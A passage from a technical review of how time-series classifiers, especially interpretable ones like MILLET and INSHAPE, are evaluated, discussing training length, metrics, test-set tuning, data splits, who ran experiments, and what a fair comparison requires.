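These differences are larger than the effect that Early and colleagues wanted to measure. Plain InceptionTime, also as an ensemble of five, scores 85.3%, which is 0.3 points below the MILLET ensemble. It would be 0.8 points above a single MILLET network and about 2.6 points above the retrained one, although all three versions of MILLET provide the same kind of explanation.

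Rehman and Mondal asked Early and colleagues why the retrained model scored lower and received no reply. Training length probably explains most of the difference. On WebTraffic, switching to the original procedure raised Rehman and Mondal's result from 88.8% to 91.8%, close to the published 92.4%.

For single MILLET networks, the original, longer training gives higher accuracy but worse probability estimates. Log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, is 1.232 with the original training and 0.530 with the shorter training. A doctor who wants to know how sure the model is might prefer the network with shorter training, even though it is less accurate.

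The choice of measure can also change the order of the competitors, as the results that Early and colleagues report for 85 datasets show:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC2 | 86.0 | 0.950 | 0.607 |
| MultiROCKET+Hydra | 85.7 | 0.875 | 0.953 |
| MILLET with InceptionTime | 85.6 | 0.939 | 1.085 |
| r-STSF | 84.2 | 0.945 | 0.723 |

r-STSF has the lowest accuracy of the four but the second-best AUROC and log loss. MultiROCKET+Hydra drops to last place on AUROC, probably because its linear classifier outputs a bare label instead of graded probabilities. *TimEE* compares models by AUROC, so its ranking may not hold for accuracy.

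### Tuning

PETSC's original procedure selected the settings with the highest accuracy on the test data, which inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 100 series. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average, and the extra six points would be luck. In practice, the inflation is smaller because different settings tend to fail on the same series, but it still favours the method tuned this way.

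Unequal tuning can change the measured cost even when no one tunes on the test data. Lee and colleagues tried five values of the penalty that controls how finely INSHAPE divides a series, and mean accuracy over 18 UCR datasets ranged from 79.0% to 86.8% depending on the value. The competing methods kept their published settings. Similar tuning might have raised their accuracy by several points, or not at all if those settings already suited the data.

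Early and colleagues avoided this by not tuning any hyperparameters, and they kept the weights from the training epoch with the lowest training loss. They expect tuning would help MILLET more than it would help the networks with average pooling, because MILLET has more parts to adjust.

### Splits

HC2's accuracy is 86.0% on the original splits of 85 UCR datasets and 89.0% on 30 splits of each of 109 datasets. Comparing one figure from each experiment would therefore show a three-point accuracy gap even though the classifier is the same.

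One such mixed comparison appears in *Backpropagation-free Deep Learning for Time-Series Classification* (2026), which reports averages over six splits of 112 UCR datasets. It reruns ROCKET on the same six splits but takes InceptionTime's results from that model's official repository. The comparison with InceptionTime may therefore partly reflect different test series, a problem that the ROCKET comparison avoids.

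Lee and colleagues used 60% of each UCR dataset for training, which can be far more or somewhat less than the standard split provides. For example, applying the 60% rule to the UEA archive, where they kept the standard splits, would give ERing 180 training series instead of 30 and SpokenArabicDigits about 5,280 instead of 6,599. MILLET did worse than plain InceptionTime on small training sets and better on large ones, so changing the amount of training data could alter the size or sign of the gap between them.

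Repeating the evaluation over several random splits makes the result depend less on any one split. *RocketPFN* uses 30 splits per dataset and keeps the archive's own split as the first, so its results can also be checked against older ones. But the splits reuse the same series, so 30 of them provide much less information than 30 new datasets would.

Random splits can also make a task too easy. Feofanov and colleagues tested models on HHAR, a collection of motion-sensor recordings, using test recordings from the same conditions as the training recordings and then from different conditions.

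| Model | Same conditions (%) | Different conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch22+ | 97.4 | 48.1 |
| TabPFN | 89.4 | 53.1 |
| MOMENT | 93.0 | 30.8 |
| MantisV2 | 98.5 | 58.2 |

MantisV2 leads Catch22+ by 1.1 points in the first test and 10.1 in the second. TabPFN, which treats every time step as a separate column in a table, trails Catch22+ by eight points in the first test and leads it by five in the second. HHAR is an extreme case, since the gap between MantisV2 and Catch22+ changed by less than two points on three collections of brain signals that Feofanov and colleagues split in the same two ways.

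### Who ran the test

Nearly all of these experiments come from teams with their own method in the comparison. A method's accuracy often falls when a rival team reruns it, as happened with ShapeConv, MILLET, XCM and MTEX-CNN. The shapelet bottleneck is an exception, as its average on the UEA archive hardly changed. A drop may mean that the original team's evaluation favoured its own method, or that the rival team trained the method badly.

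The *Bake off redux* team had no stake in r-STSF or RDST, which makes its results for them more trustworthy than most, but two of its three members had helped to develop HC2. *Neuralized Multi-Wavelet Decomposition for Time Series Classification and Forecasting* (2026) tests its own method against both MILLET and HC2. On three datasets of electrical devices and three of cricket umpires' signals, MILLET's error rate averages 17.4% and HC2's 17.7%. MILLET is more accurate on four of the six, less accurate on one and ties on one. Six datasets are too few to show that MILLET is more accurate in general, but the result agrees with Early and colleagues' finding that the two are close.

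### What a fair test would hold fixed

To isolate how providing an explanation affects accuracy, a test should compare two versions of one network that differ only in the part that provides it. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* does this for pretraining by comparing each pretrained network with an untrained one of the same architecture. A similar test of MILLET would give the average-pooling network the same padding and dropout as MILLET, and a test of INSHAPE would add the missing InceptionTime baseline.

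Both versions would need the same number of networks in the ensemble and the same tuning budget, with all choices made on the training data. It would be better to train each version until its accuracy on series held out from the training data stops improving than to train both for the same time, because one may need longer to learn.

Comparisons also have to hold the degree of interpretability fixed. Simplifying ProtoTSNet's explanations lowered its accuracy on Libras by 4.9 points, so a team could narrow the accuracy gap by making the explanations harder to read.

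A developer choosing a model also needs a comparison against the best black box available. The team should choose that black box before seeing any test results, and someone whose own method is not being compared should run the experiment. If the recordings come from several people, devices or bottles, the test set should include people, devices or bottles that are absent from the training data.

This second comparison needs far more datasets than the first. The accuracy gaps between ProtoTSNet and ROCKET have a standard deviation of 15 points, so estimating the mean gap to within one point at 95% confidence would take about 860 datasets. The 133 datasets in Multiverse would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The accuracy gap between two versions of the same network should vary less across datasets, so a much smaller collection could reveal a one-point loss in accuracy.
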